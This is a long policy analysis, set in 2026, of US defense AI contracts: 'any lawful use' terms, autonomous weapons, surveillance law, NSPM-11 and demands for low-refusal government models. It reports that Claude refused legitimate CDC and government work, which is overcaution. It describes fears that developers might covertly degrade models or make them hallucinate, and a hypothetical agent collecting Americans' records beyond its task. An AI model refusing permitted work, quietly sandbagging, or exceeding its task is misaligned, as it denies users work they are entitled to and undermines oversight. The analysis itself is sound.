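The limit on autonomous weapons is weaker than OpenAI has described. A company spokesperson told The Intercept that the agreement allows no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems." The clause prohibits this use only where another rule already requires human control. *All Lawful Use*, published on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, argues that the main such rule is the department's Directive 3000.09. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment," but the department decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive.

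OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The expert considered this reading very unusual because the opening permission mentions "applicable law" without specifying a date. OpenAI's best evidence is that the contract's sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence on human control gives no date. The question became a practical one in June, when Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. If OpenAI is right, its models remain subject to the 2023 version.

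The March amendment on purchased data is the most substantial written limit. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army quoted by thezvi, pointed out that intelligence agencies may now analyze commercial databases about Americans with little to stop them, so a ban would be new. He then tried to defeat the clause as a hostile government lawyer might. FISA defines surveillance as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could say that sifting purchased location records is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continued activity, so they might not cover a single query about who attended a certain mosque and booked a trip to New York. Carson still considered the clause an improvement if both sides act in good faith.

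The department had reportedly insisted on this kind of analysis in its talks with Anthropic a few days earlier. It may have given OpenAI what it refused Anthropic, perhaps because it trusted OpenAI more. Or it may have read OpenAI's words much as Carson's imaginary lawyer did, and so given up little.

The clause on safety systems could matter most. Astral Codex Ten questions how OpenAI could enforce its limits unless its safeguards may block some lawful requests, and OpenAI has not published the wording that would settle this. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that an "all lawful use" term would make it a breach of contract to build safeguards that deliberately refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. Writing a restriction into the contract would make such safeguards legitimate. He does not vouch for this theory. If it is correct, the term affects monitoring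 and training as well as the written policy, and signing it may oblige a company to change its model. The theory would also explain why Anthropic held out for two bans it could not enforce on a deployed model.

### Google, xAI and the agreements of May 2026

Much less is known about the other labs' terms. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI had signed for classified work by early March, while Michael was still trying to bring in Google. Only one clause of Google's later agreement is public, and it denies the company any veto over lawful operational decisions. It is unclear whether Google negotiated limits like OpenAI's, and none of xAI's wording is public.

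In the contract papers that The Intercept obtained, OpenAI's include a section on system oversight, while Google's and xAI's do not. But the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks, which may contain such a section. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails."

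On May 1 the department announced a larger group of suppliers for its classified networks. The Washington Times (2026) counted seven companies and other accounts give eight, because the list grew during the day. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that the morning press release listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and that Michael's office added Oracle a few hours later in a post on X. SpaceX was on the list because it now includes xAI. A Pentagon spokesperson said that some of the eight were still finalizing the details, so it is slightly too strong to say that all of them had signed.

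Of the eight companies, only OpenAI, Google and xAI had received the 2025 awards for frontier models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Agreeing to "lawful operational use" is probably a smaller concession for a company that rents out computing power than for a lab with a published policy against weapons. So the list is better evidence that the department could find suppliers who would accept its terms than that eight companies gave up restrictions they cared about.

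Michael said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," and that one partner had not wanted to work in the way the department wanted. A wider choice of suppliers protects the military if one has a technical failure or goes bankrupt. It also means that no single company can win many concessions by refusing the department's terms.

### The presidential memorandum

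In June, Trump extended the pressure on suppliers beyond the Defense Department. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the whole "national security enterprise," which includes the CIA and other intelligence agencies that Hegseth's memorandum did not cover. NSPM-11 replaced the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI.

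In it, Trump directed agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval." He did not mention usage policies or lawful use. Michael had warned of such interference on a podcast in March, saying that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to hallucinate on purpose or to ignore instructions.

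The rule concerns what a supplier is able to do, whereas the "any lawful use" term concerns what the customer is permitted to do. Judged by ability alone, Anthropic's arrangement appears to comply, because the company has no control over a deployed model. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the rule, because if a classifier run by OpenAI blocks an analyst's request, it has prevented a use in the ordinary sense of "prevent". Government approval might resolve this, but the rule's wording leaves unclear whether approval excuses all the listed actions or only modification. Anthropic, which the department excluded, thus seems to have had less technical power over its product than OpenAI, which replaced it.

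A written ban is a borderline case because the supplier's ability to enforce it depends on who hosts the model. If the model runs on government systems, a supplier that objects to a use can complain or sue, but it cannot block the use. If the supplier hosts the model, it has both the right and the means to suspend a customer for breaking the policy. No developer can fully satisfy the rule at the training stage, because whoever trains a replacement model can change its behavior before delivery. The government can then only test the model it receives.

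Trump also told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The instruction covers subcontractors, so an agency would have to end an integrator's arrangement with such a lab as well as the agency's own contract with it. Agencies may end a contract for default, which means the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. They may grant waivers of up to one year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

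It is debatable whether keeping a use restriction counts as such a pattern. One refusal in one negotiation does not look like repeated conduct, but the policies in question are broad. They include making the most advanced models available "without delay" and removing unnecessary barriers to deployment, and an official could describe a use restriction as such a barrier.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the memorandum, which it dates to June 6, as a turn toward restraint, partly because it forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities." The effect on suppliers is closer to the opposite. The surveillance rule forbids what was already unlawful, so it does not change the legal analysis of purchased data that had worried Anthropic.

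### The argument over who decides

The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters elect the president, who commands the military, and Congress, which passes the laws that limit what the military may do, but they don't elect the managers of an AI company. A person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michael has argued the government, not individual tech firms, should have the final say. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that commanders face operational uncertainty when a vendor they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

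Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company argued that a seller who declines to sell something for a certain purpose is not giving the buyer orders. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that its lawyer told appeals judges the government can simply not buy the model if it does not meet the government's needs. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another vendor. Thayer, too, grants that a company may "decline its business." The right to part ways was not in dispute, but the courts have divided over the penalties that followed. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the government's most important win.

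The government's best reply is that switching suppliers takes time, and a commander cannot do it in the middle of an operation. According to thezvi, Claude was the only large language model working on classified networks in early March. The military kept using it in the war with Iran after deciding to drop it. Michael also told the court that an Anthropic executive, in a remark to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei said Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. Still, a military that depends on one supplier has reason to be uneasy when that supplier starts to question how its product is used.

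This argument is much stronger against permissions granted case by case than against a fixed ban. If a commander has to call a company for an exception, the company is involved in the operation. Planners can work around a ban agreed in advance, and the department was free to reject it before signing. Anthropic's offer of real-time exceptions was more permissive than an absolute ban, so it probably hurt the company's case by involving it in operations. Dependence on one supplier is a reason to have several, which the department had arranged by May. It can then leave a restricted model out of the operations where the restriction matters.

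The sellers' best reply to the democratic argument is that "lawful" often means what the executive branch says it means. The department writes its own policy on autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten also recalls that, during the War on Terror, President Bush's Office of Legal Counsel claimed he had inherent power to authorize the mass collection of Americans' telephone and internet records without warrants. Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the program, and Congress eventually ended it. A company that signs an "any lawful use" term in such a period relies on the judgment of government lawyers whose opinions it may never see.

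The government can rightly argue that a court or Congress should correct a bad legal opinion, and that a ban in one company's contract is a poor substitute because it protects the public only until a competitor offers the same product without it. OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of Anthropic's refusal. But this argument does not oblige a company to sell before a court or Congress acts.

The department's own conduct makes it harder to say what its principle is. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's bans would have restricted little that it wanted to do at the time, and it was defending its freedom to change its mind. A few days after rejecting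 those bans, it accepted OpenAI's clause on purchased data, which on a natural reading also limits lawful conduct. That clause begins with what "the Department understands" the limit to prohibit. The department may find it easier to accept a restriction worded as its own understanding than one taken from a supplier's policy, even if a court would enforce both the same way.

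## The disputed uses: autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans

Anthropic defended its two remaining restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, partly by arguing that its model was not good enough for either use. That argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance, and even for weapons it is only one of several objections.

### Three objections to autonomous weapons

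In the lawsuit, the government did not dispute the general point behind Amodei's claim that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts that language models can depart from their developers' goals or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and that the risk rises when a model acts with little supervision. An analyst has a chance to catch a model's wrong answer, but when a weapon acts on one, nobody can catch the error before the strike. If every drone in a swarm runs the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once.

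The reliability objection would no longer apply if models improved enough. The threshold depends on what they are compared with, since soldiers and older targeting software also make mistakes. If Claude distinguished combatants from civilians more accurately than the people it replaced, reliability would be a reason to use it.

A moral objection to autonomous weapons would remain even if they made fewer errors than humans. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." On this view, a machine should not decide to kill a person, because no one has weighed that death and taken responsibility for it.

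Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that 75 percent of Americans polled by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said decisions about lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment. But the alternative in the question was to leave such decisions entirely to AI, which few people defend. Respondents may also have favored human judgment because they think AI makes too many mistakes, so the poll does not show how many would still object to letting an accurate machine decide.

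Senator Ruben Gallego raised a third objection in comments to NOTUS, that taking humans out of these decisions makes killing easier and so makes it easier to go to war. This objection gets stronger as the technology improves, because a government risks less by starting a war with weapons that work well. In a January 2026 essay on "AI-enabled totalitarianism", Amodei raised a related worry about abuses within democracies, and a more capable model would make that danger worse too.

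Anthropic made both reliability and moral arguments. In its emails to the department it stressed how its models behave and fail, but in court it also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values." If reliability is the only obstacle, the department can run tests and present the results. Test results would not answer a moral objection, so a department that heard one could reasonably expect the ban to remain even if the models improved.

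### The department's reply

The Department of Defense answers that its directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which OpenAI's contract cites, already covers such weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and testing in realistic conditions. According to the department's summary, the people who authorize or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war. An official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool.

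If these rules work as intended, the reliability objection adds little, because an unreliable model would fail its tests and never get into a weapon. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the directive's 2023 revision, takes roughly this view. He told NOTUS he was not very worried about another revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. His view gives some support to the prediction that military buyers demand more reliability, but it is one former official's expectation rather than a record of what the department has bought or rejected.

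The directive also has gaps. When the department issued it, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early laboratory work and field experiments, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not apply to the CIA, which has taken an active part in using armed drones. A supplier that relied on the directive instead of its own ban would therefore have no protection against the CIA using its model in autonomous weapons.

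The text can also change often, because Trump's June order requires an annual review in addition to the immediate update. Senator Mike Rounds argued for such flexibility, telling NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date six months after someone writes it. The question of which version binds suppliers, already unsettled in OpenAI's case, could then come up again every year.

Even officials have disagreed about how strict the rules are. According to Lawfare, some leaders inside the department saw the original 2012 version as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems, although it only added a review.

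### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop." That is hard to reconcile with the department's own definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

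Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol a valley for an hour and attack any armored vehicle it finds. The officer has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, but nobody approves each attack. If being "in the loop" includes launching the weapon, the official is right, and a human is in the loop of every autonomous weapon that someone switches on. If it means approving each target, the directive allows weapons with no human in the loop. In much of the public argument, people are using the phrase in these two different senses.

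The definition is also broader than many critics' idea of a killer robot, because it includes weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves even if a supervisor can override them. Navies have used such weapons for decades, in the form of automatic guns that protect warships from incoming missiles, because a missile can arrive before a person can decide what to do. Michael therefore had a good reason to raise missile defense with Anthropic, since a ban on everything the department calls an autonomous weapon would cover systems that hardly anyone wants to give up.

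Some lawmakers would widen the term further. S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress, applies to a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The change from "and" to "or" means a weapon system could count as autonomous even if it only identified targets and left the firing to a person. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) extends beyond weapons to AI systems capable of "selecting, recommending, or engaging targets" without meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment.

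| Wording | Supervised automatic missile defense | Drone that picks its own vehicles | Software that lists targets for an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: "select and engage" | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| S. 4697: "identify, select, or engage" | Covered | Covered | Arguable, if the software is part of a weapon system |
| House amendment: "selecting, recommending, or engaging" | Only if human judgment is inadequate | Only if human judgment is inadequate | Only if human judgment is inadequate |
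| Anthropic's ban: "lethal autonomous warfare" | Unclear | Covered | Not covered |

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means. The standard for human involvement is just as unsettled. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the American phrase with the British "meaningful human control" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care." A contract that used the British or NATO wording would be as open to interpretation as one that used the American wording.

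The last column of the table matters most for today's language models, because listing targets is closer to what they do. NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers were presumably working at once, but some may have had little time to check the software's output. In the same period, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not say that a model chose the school, but bad information can lead to a mistaken strike even when no weapon is acting autonomously.

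The reliability argument therefore applies to target lists almost as well as to autonomous weapons, yet Anthropic allowed the lists. The best defense of this distinction is that a human reviewer has at least a chance to notice an error. That chance depends on how much time and information the reviewer has, and a ban on autonomous warfare does not protect either.

### What the law allows agencies to do with data

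US surveillance law mostly regulates how an agency obtains information and places far fewer limits on how it may analyze what it already has. The rules depend on where the data came from.

The government faces the fewest legal barriers when it buys data. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that they generally lose this protection for records they give to a bank or telephone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court made an exception, requiring a warrant for a week of a phone's past locations. It said it was not considering collection for foreign affairs or national security. In that case, the government had compelled phone companies to hand over the records. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for location data it bought. A 1986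 law stops phone and internet companies from giving the government certain customer records without legal process, but it does not cover most data brokers, which get their information from apps and advertisers.

Defense intelligence agencies' internal rules require an authorized intelligence purpose for collecting information about Americans. But the same rules treat data that anyone can buy as publicly available, which makes it one of the easier kinds to collect.

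The main law on communications surveillance is FISA, passed in 1978, which generally requires a court order for wiretaps inside the United States. In 2008 Congress added section 702 so that agencies could get foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate warrant for each target. A 1981 executive order governs most other collection abroad, usually with no court involved. Both kinds of collection pick up Americans' calls and messages to foreigners. Agencies may keep and search some of this material under procedures that the attorney general approves, and a special court reviews the procedures for section 702.

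The Privacy Act of 1974 covers the government's own records on citizens and permanent residents. It limits sharing between agencies and restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But intelligence and law enforcement agencies can claim broad exemptions. The act also applies mainly to records that an agency looks up by a person's name or identifying number. A search for everyone who visited two addresses may fall outside the act because it does not start with a name, although a file on each person it found might well be covered.

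### Profiles of a whole city

An agency might buy several sets of data on a city with a million phones. One set lists each phone's locations under an advertising number, without a name. A phone that spends most nights at one house probably belongs to someone who lives there, and public property records may supply the name. Another set contains browsing histories, often under the same advertising number, so the agency can link them directly to the phone's locations.

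The third set is card payments, also without names, but with the shop and the minute of each purchase. If 100 phones were in or near the shop at that minute, one purchase narrows the cardholder's phone to those 100. Suppose a second purchase, in another part of the city, also fits 100 phones out of the million. If shoppers moved around at random, the expected number of wrong phones fitting both purchases would be 100 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01, so two purchases would usually be enough to identify the phone. In practice, neighbors shop in the same places, so it might take a few more.

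An ordinary database could do all of this, but a language model can also interpret the records. It can read a resident's searches, purchases and visits and write that she is probably pregnant, attends a certain mosque, is behind on her rent and went to two protests. If a human analyst needed four hours for each profile, a million profiles would take 2,000 analysts a year. With a model, the agency mostly needs computing power.

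The agencies read the law as requiring no warrant for any of the three purchases. The agency would still need an intelligence purpose. A search for foreign spies might qualify, but curiosity about a city would not. The software would have to process everybody's data to find a few spies, so it is hard to tell mass surveillance from a legitimate search by looking only at the data.

Errors would also affect many people. Suppose ten spies live among a million residents, and the model finds all ten but wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag about 1,000 innocent people, so roughly 99 percent of its suspects would be innocent. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) warns that models misread context and nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and may misidentify people or groups as threats.

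The city shows what Anthropic meant when it told the department that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. The rules on buying data treat each purchase separately, and for a long time the cost of combining the data protected people's privacy better than the rules did. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in a 2012 case about GPS tracking, writing that the greatest protections of privacy before computers had been practical ones. On this argument, Congress's failure to forbid the individual purchases does not mean that it approved combining them into a file on every resident.

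The company also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. For example, an agent told to investigate one foreign suspect could pull his American neighbors' records without being asked. Better models might solve this reliability problem, but they would not solve the first problem and would make the profiles more accurate.

The opposing argument is that Congress, rather than a vendor, should fix any gap in the law. Congress has known for years that agencies buy this data. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying much of it without legal process, but the Senate did not take up the bill. A company that bans the analysis by contract achieves part of what the bill's supporters could not get through Congress.

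Anthropic's argument is convincing about the statutes, most of which predate the smartphone, but weaker as a claim that lawmakers have been caught unaware. Still, the Senate did not endorse profiling by failing to act. It left in place old rules that don't address the question, so the government can't say that a vendor with this restriction is overruling Congress.

### What intelligence agencies want from models

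Intelligence agencies have ordinary reasons to want software that combines information from different sources. According to Toh, they use AI to investigate drug trafficking networks, find potential targets for military strikes and search social media for threats of violence. These tasks all involve connecting small pieces of information about many people, and Toh points out that the same work can reveal people's relationships, movements, habits and political views.

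The June memorandum, NSPM-11, gives a fuller list of what these agencies and the military are supposed to look for. The White House calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." A robust system keeps working outside its intended conditions. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system, and steerability means being able to shape its internal behavior toward given objectives. Trump also told defense and intelligence leaders to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, so that their staff would no longer have weaker tools than the public. He gave them 120 days to start exchanges of data and models that work across separate secure networks.

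These buyers want models that are both newer and more dependable, and the memorandum does not set a priority for when the two conflict. A supplier's restrictions are most likely to cause trouble over steerability. If being steerable means following the agency's objectives, a model that declines to analyze purchased data about Americans is not steerable, even if its developer trained it to decline. The shared exchanges could also make it easier to combine different agencies' records, though Trump did not order anyone to build profiles of Americans.

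According to Toh, the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires heads of intelligence agencies to track whether their AI is effective, safe and lawful. Agencies must also develop testing standards for widely available models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Toh calls this framework "threadbare" next to the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, which NSPM-11 has since rescinded. The memorandum says that AI use must respect civil liberties, but the privacy group EPIC calls this "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

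### Attempts to write the limits into law

The 2026 defense act does little to restrict autonomous weapons. It requires the department to tell congressional committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, which weapons the waiver covers, why, and for how long. Toh notes that the act does not limit the waivers.

Several senators tried to go further in June 2026, after the Anthropic dispute. Adam Schiff proposed the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (*HALO Act of 2026*). The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* was introduced on June 4. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a measure by Mark Kelly that also uses the phrase "ultimate human responsibility," according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Gillibrand's bill, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence*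 (2026), would also have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons.

The committee put a milder version into its defense bill for fiscal 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Republicans accepted text that largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and the weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would have to log failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but the committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting.

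For other weapons, the bill forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment," according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The directive uses the same standard. The drone in the valley would remain legal if the officer's decision to launch it counted as appropriate judgment, so the bill would make the department's position harder to abandon but would not adopt Anthropic's. Liang describes the committee as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons. The committee also proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems.

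The surveillance provision could change more. Bloomberg Law describes a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, which on its face would cover the city profiles. NOTUS describes a narrower ban on tracking "constitutionally protected groups or individuals," and Liang found the text less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. Under either description, the ban would apply only to the military, so the FBI could still build the profiles. The House amendment lists AI surveillance as a risk only where it "implicate[s]" the Fourth Amendment or federal privacy law, and in the agencies' view, buying data often implicates neither.

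If Congress forbade a use, contracts with an "any lawful use" term would no longer permit it. The limit would apply to every supplier's model at once, which no vendor's policy can achieve, and a company could not lose business by insisting on it. Labs that care about these limits therefore have good reason to want legislation, even if they have already signed the term.

The House committee's version deferred more to the department. It told the department to update its own directive and, as Rocco points out, added no stronger requirements for human control. The last step LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists for the Senate bill is a July 27 motion to begin considering it. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House had passed its version by mid-October, but the Senate's had passed only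 in committee.

The department is meanwhile organizing to use more of these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and two months later officials issued a schedule for setting it up, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

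## Government versions of models and the demand for fewer refusals

Laws and contracts determine what an agency may do with a model, but the model can still refuse an analyst's lawful request. Labs address this by offering government versions, which they train or configure for national security customers. Removing a refusal may make a model more useful without making it less safe, or it may remove a safeguard. Labs have published little about which refusals they remove.

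### Claude Gov

The Defense Department began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for government, in March 2025. That August, Anthropic agreed to offer it to all three branches of government under an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government.

According to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, which reprints a March 2026 decision, one difference between Claude Gov and the public model is that Claude Gov can analyze documents marked "Top Secret." If a member of the public pastes in such a document, it may well have leaked, so it is reasonable for a public model to handle it cautiously. A cleared analyst on a classified network reads these documents routinely. A model that treats both users alike will be either too permissive with the public or too restrictive with the analyst.

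The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has only some of the protections on commercial Claude. Its terms are looser, and its monitoring system logs risk scores but cannot intervene, so only the model's training can stop a request. The scores might help the department or a contractor find misuse afterward, if either reads them. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so it cannot use them to correct a model that refuses too much or too little.

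### The CDC's refusals in two courts

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial Claude model when it ran into refusals in 2025. The district court's order does not list the prompts. Anthropic trains Claude not to help anyone make biological weapons, and public health staff presumably ask many questions about dangerous pathogens, so this training could have caused the refusals. When Anthropic heard about the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

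The government's lawyers repeatedly cited this episode as evidence against Anthropic, but the district court gave it little weight. The court found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix. Apart from the negotiations over use restrictions, Anthropic's government customers had given the company only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

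A month later, the D.C. Circuit took a much harsher view of refusals in Anthropic's parallel case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion," and counted this in favor of excluding the company. The court did not say in that summary which version of Claude had refused. If it had the CDC in mind, Anthropic could already fix the problem by adjusting the model or supplying the government version.

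The majority was also struck by how Anthropic trains Claude. Besides disabling specific tasks, such as making chemical or nuclear weapons, the company trains the model on a written "constitution" of general principles. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said these include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality." Broad principles are supposed to help a model handle situations its developers did not foresee, but a military customer has reason to worry about them because it can't get a complete list of what the model will decline to do.

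The government told the district court it feared that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect the company's own moral judgments. If a model quietly gave worse answers on certain subjects, this would be much harder to detect than an open refusal, which users see at once and can complain about, as the CDC's staff evidently did. A low refusal rate would not reveal the problem.

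### OpenAI's Mission Models

Much less is known about OpenAI's government version, and the main document about it is disputed. The Intercept sued for contract records and obtained an updated version of the company's 2025 prototype agreement, labeled P00003. It required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets." The document defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates."

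OpenAI says it never agreed to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the department proposed the language in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. An aide to Michael suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days afterward, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A department spokesperson then said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI."

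The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft, though OpenAI's denial is specific and a records office can release the wrong draft. The Intercept also has a separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day but does not prove that the accepted text included the disputed words. Either party could settle the matter by publishing the executed version, but neither had done so when The Intercept reported the dispute.

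Under both sides' explanations, the department wrote the phrase, so it is reasonably clear that the department asked for a model that rarely refuses. The underlying work also seems to have continued. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, signed on February 27, has the same heading about refining Mission Models, but all the text under it is blacked out.

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used." The phrase can also have a milder meaning, because the document does not specify which requests the model should rarely refuse. The department may have meant only requests that are lawful and suit the user's job, in which case it was asking for few false refusals, as any customer would. If it meant all requests, the ideal Mission Model would help with anything, including a war crime.

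OpenAI's public position implies that its models still refuse some uses. In a statement for The Intercept's wider report on the contracts, Evans said the company's tools support legitimate national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced." He may have meant the models themselves or the classifiers OpenAI runs alongside them, which are easier to change than the models.

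In March 2026, civilian purchasing officials proposed a version of the demand that recognized this difference. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* stated that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies, but that suppliers did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), interpreted the rule as affecting filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is running. A supplier might therefore have had to switch off a filter but could have left a trained refusal in place, even though the two look much the same to the user.

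GSA dropped the rule in June, along with the government's license to use the system for any lawful purpose. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the new license covers only the commercially available features needed for the contract. The law firm had warned that the two March provisions were among the most serious practical problems for contractors whose products have built-in safety guardrails. For ordinary government work, the demand for fewer refusals did not get past the draft stage. The Defense Department's wording went further because it described the model the company was supposed to build.

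### The objectivity criterion

Hegseth's January 2026 order on "model objectivity" concerns the content of a model's answers rather than how often it refuses to give them. The order made a set of benchmarks, due by April 9, a primary procurement criterion. In the passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth writes that diversity, equity and inclusion and "social ideology" have no place in the department, and he rules out models whose ideological tuning interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts."

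This could count as a demand for reliability. A model that distorts facts to suit anyone's politics is a bad source for an intelligence analyst, and a benchmark could easily check its answers about a missile's range or a regulation's text. A comment published by the R Street Institute accepts that military AI needs accurate facts but calls objectivity much harder to define and measure than the order suggests. It questions what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities."

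Suppose a country moves 40,000 troops to its border. Analysts with the same evidence may disagree about whether it is planning an invasion or an exercise. A benchmark with one correct answer would reward models for agreeing with whoever wrote the answer key. Testers could compare models more fairly by asking each for a probability in many such cases and checking the forecasts against what later happened. That takes months or years unless the testers use past crises, which may be in the models' training data.

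Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) also lists the 30-day deadline for deploying new models as a primary criterion, and that deadline allows much less time. Quick tests of well-known facts would fit into 30 days, as would tests for political phrases that officials dislike. A supplier could pass the second kind by tuning its model toward the current administration's opinions, but that would also be ideological tuning.

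### Two studies of refusals

FitzGerald and colleagues found that refusal rates vary widely among public models. They also ran the same 221 questions on three military models made by their employer, EdgeRunner AI. Veterans, mainly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions and tried to choose requests common in military work. The researchers keep the questions private for security reasons, but members of the military and civil servants can ask to audit them.

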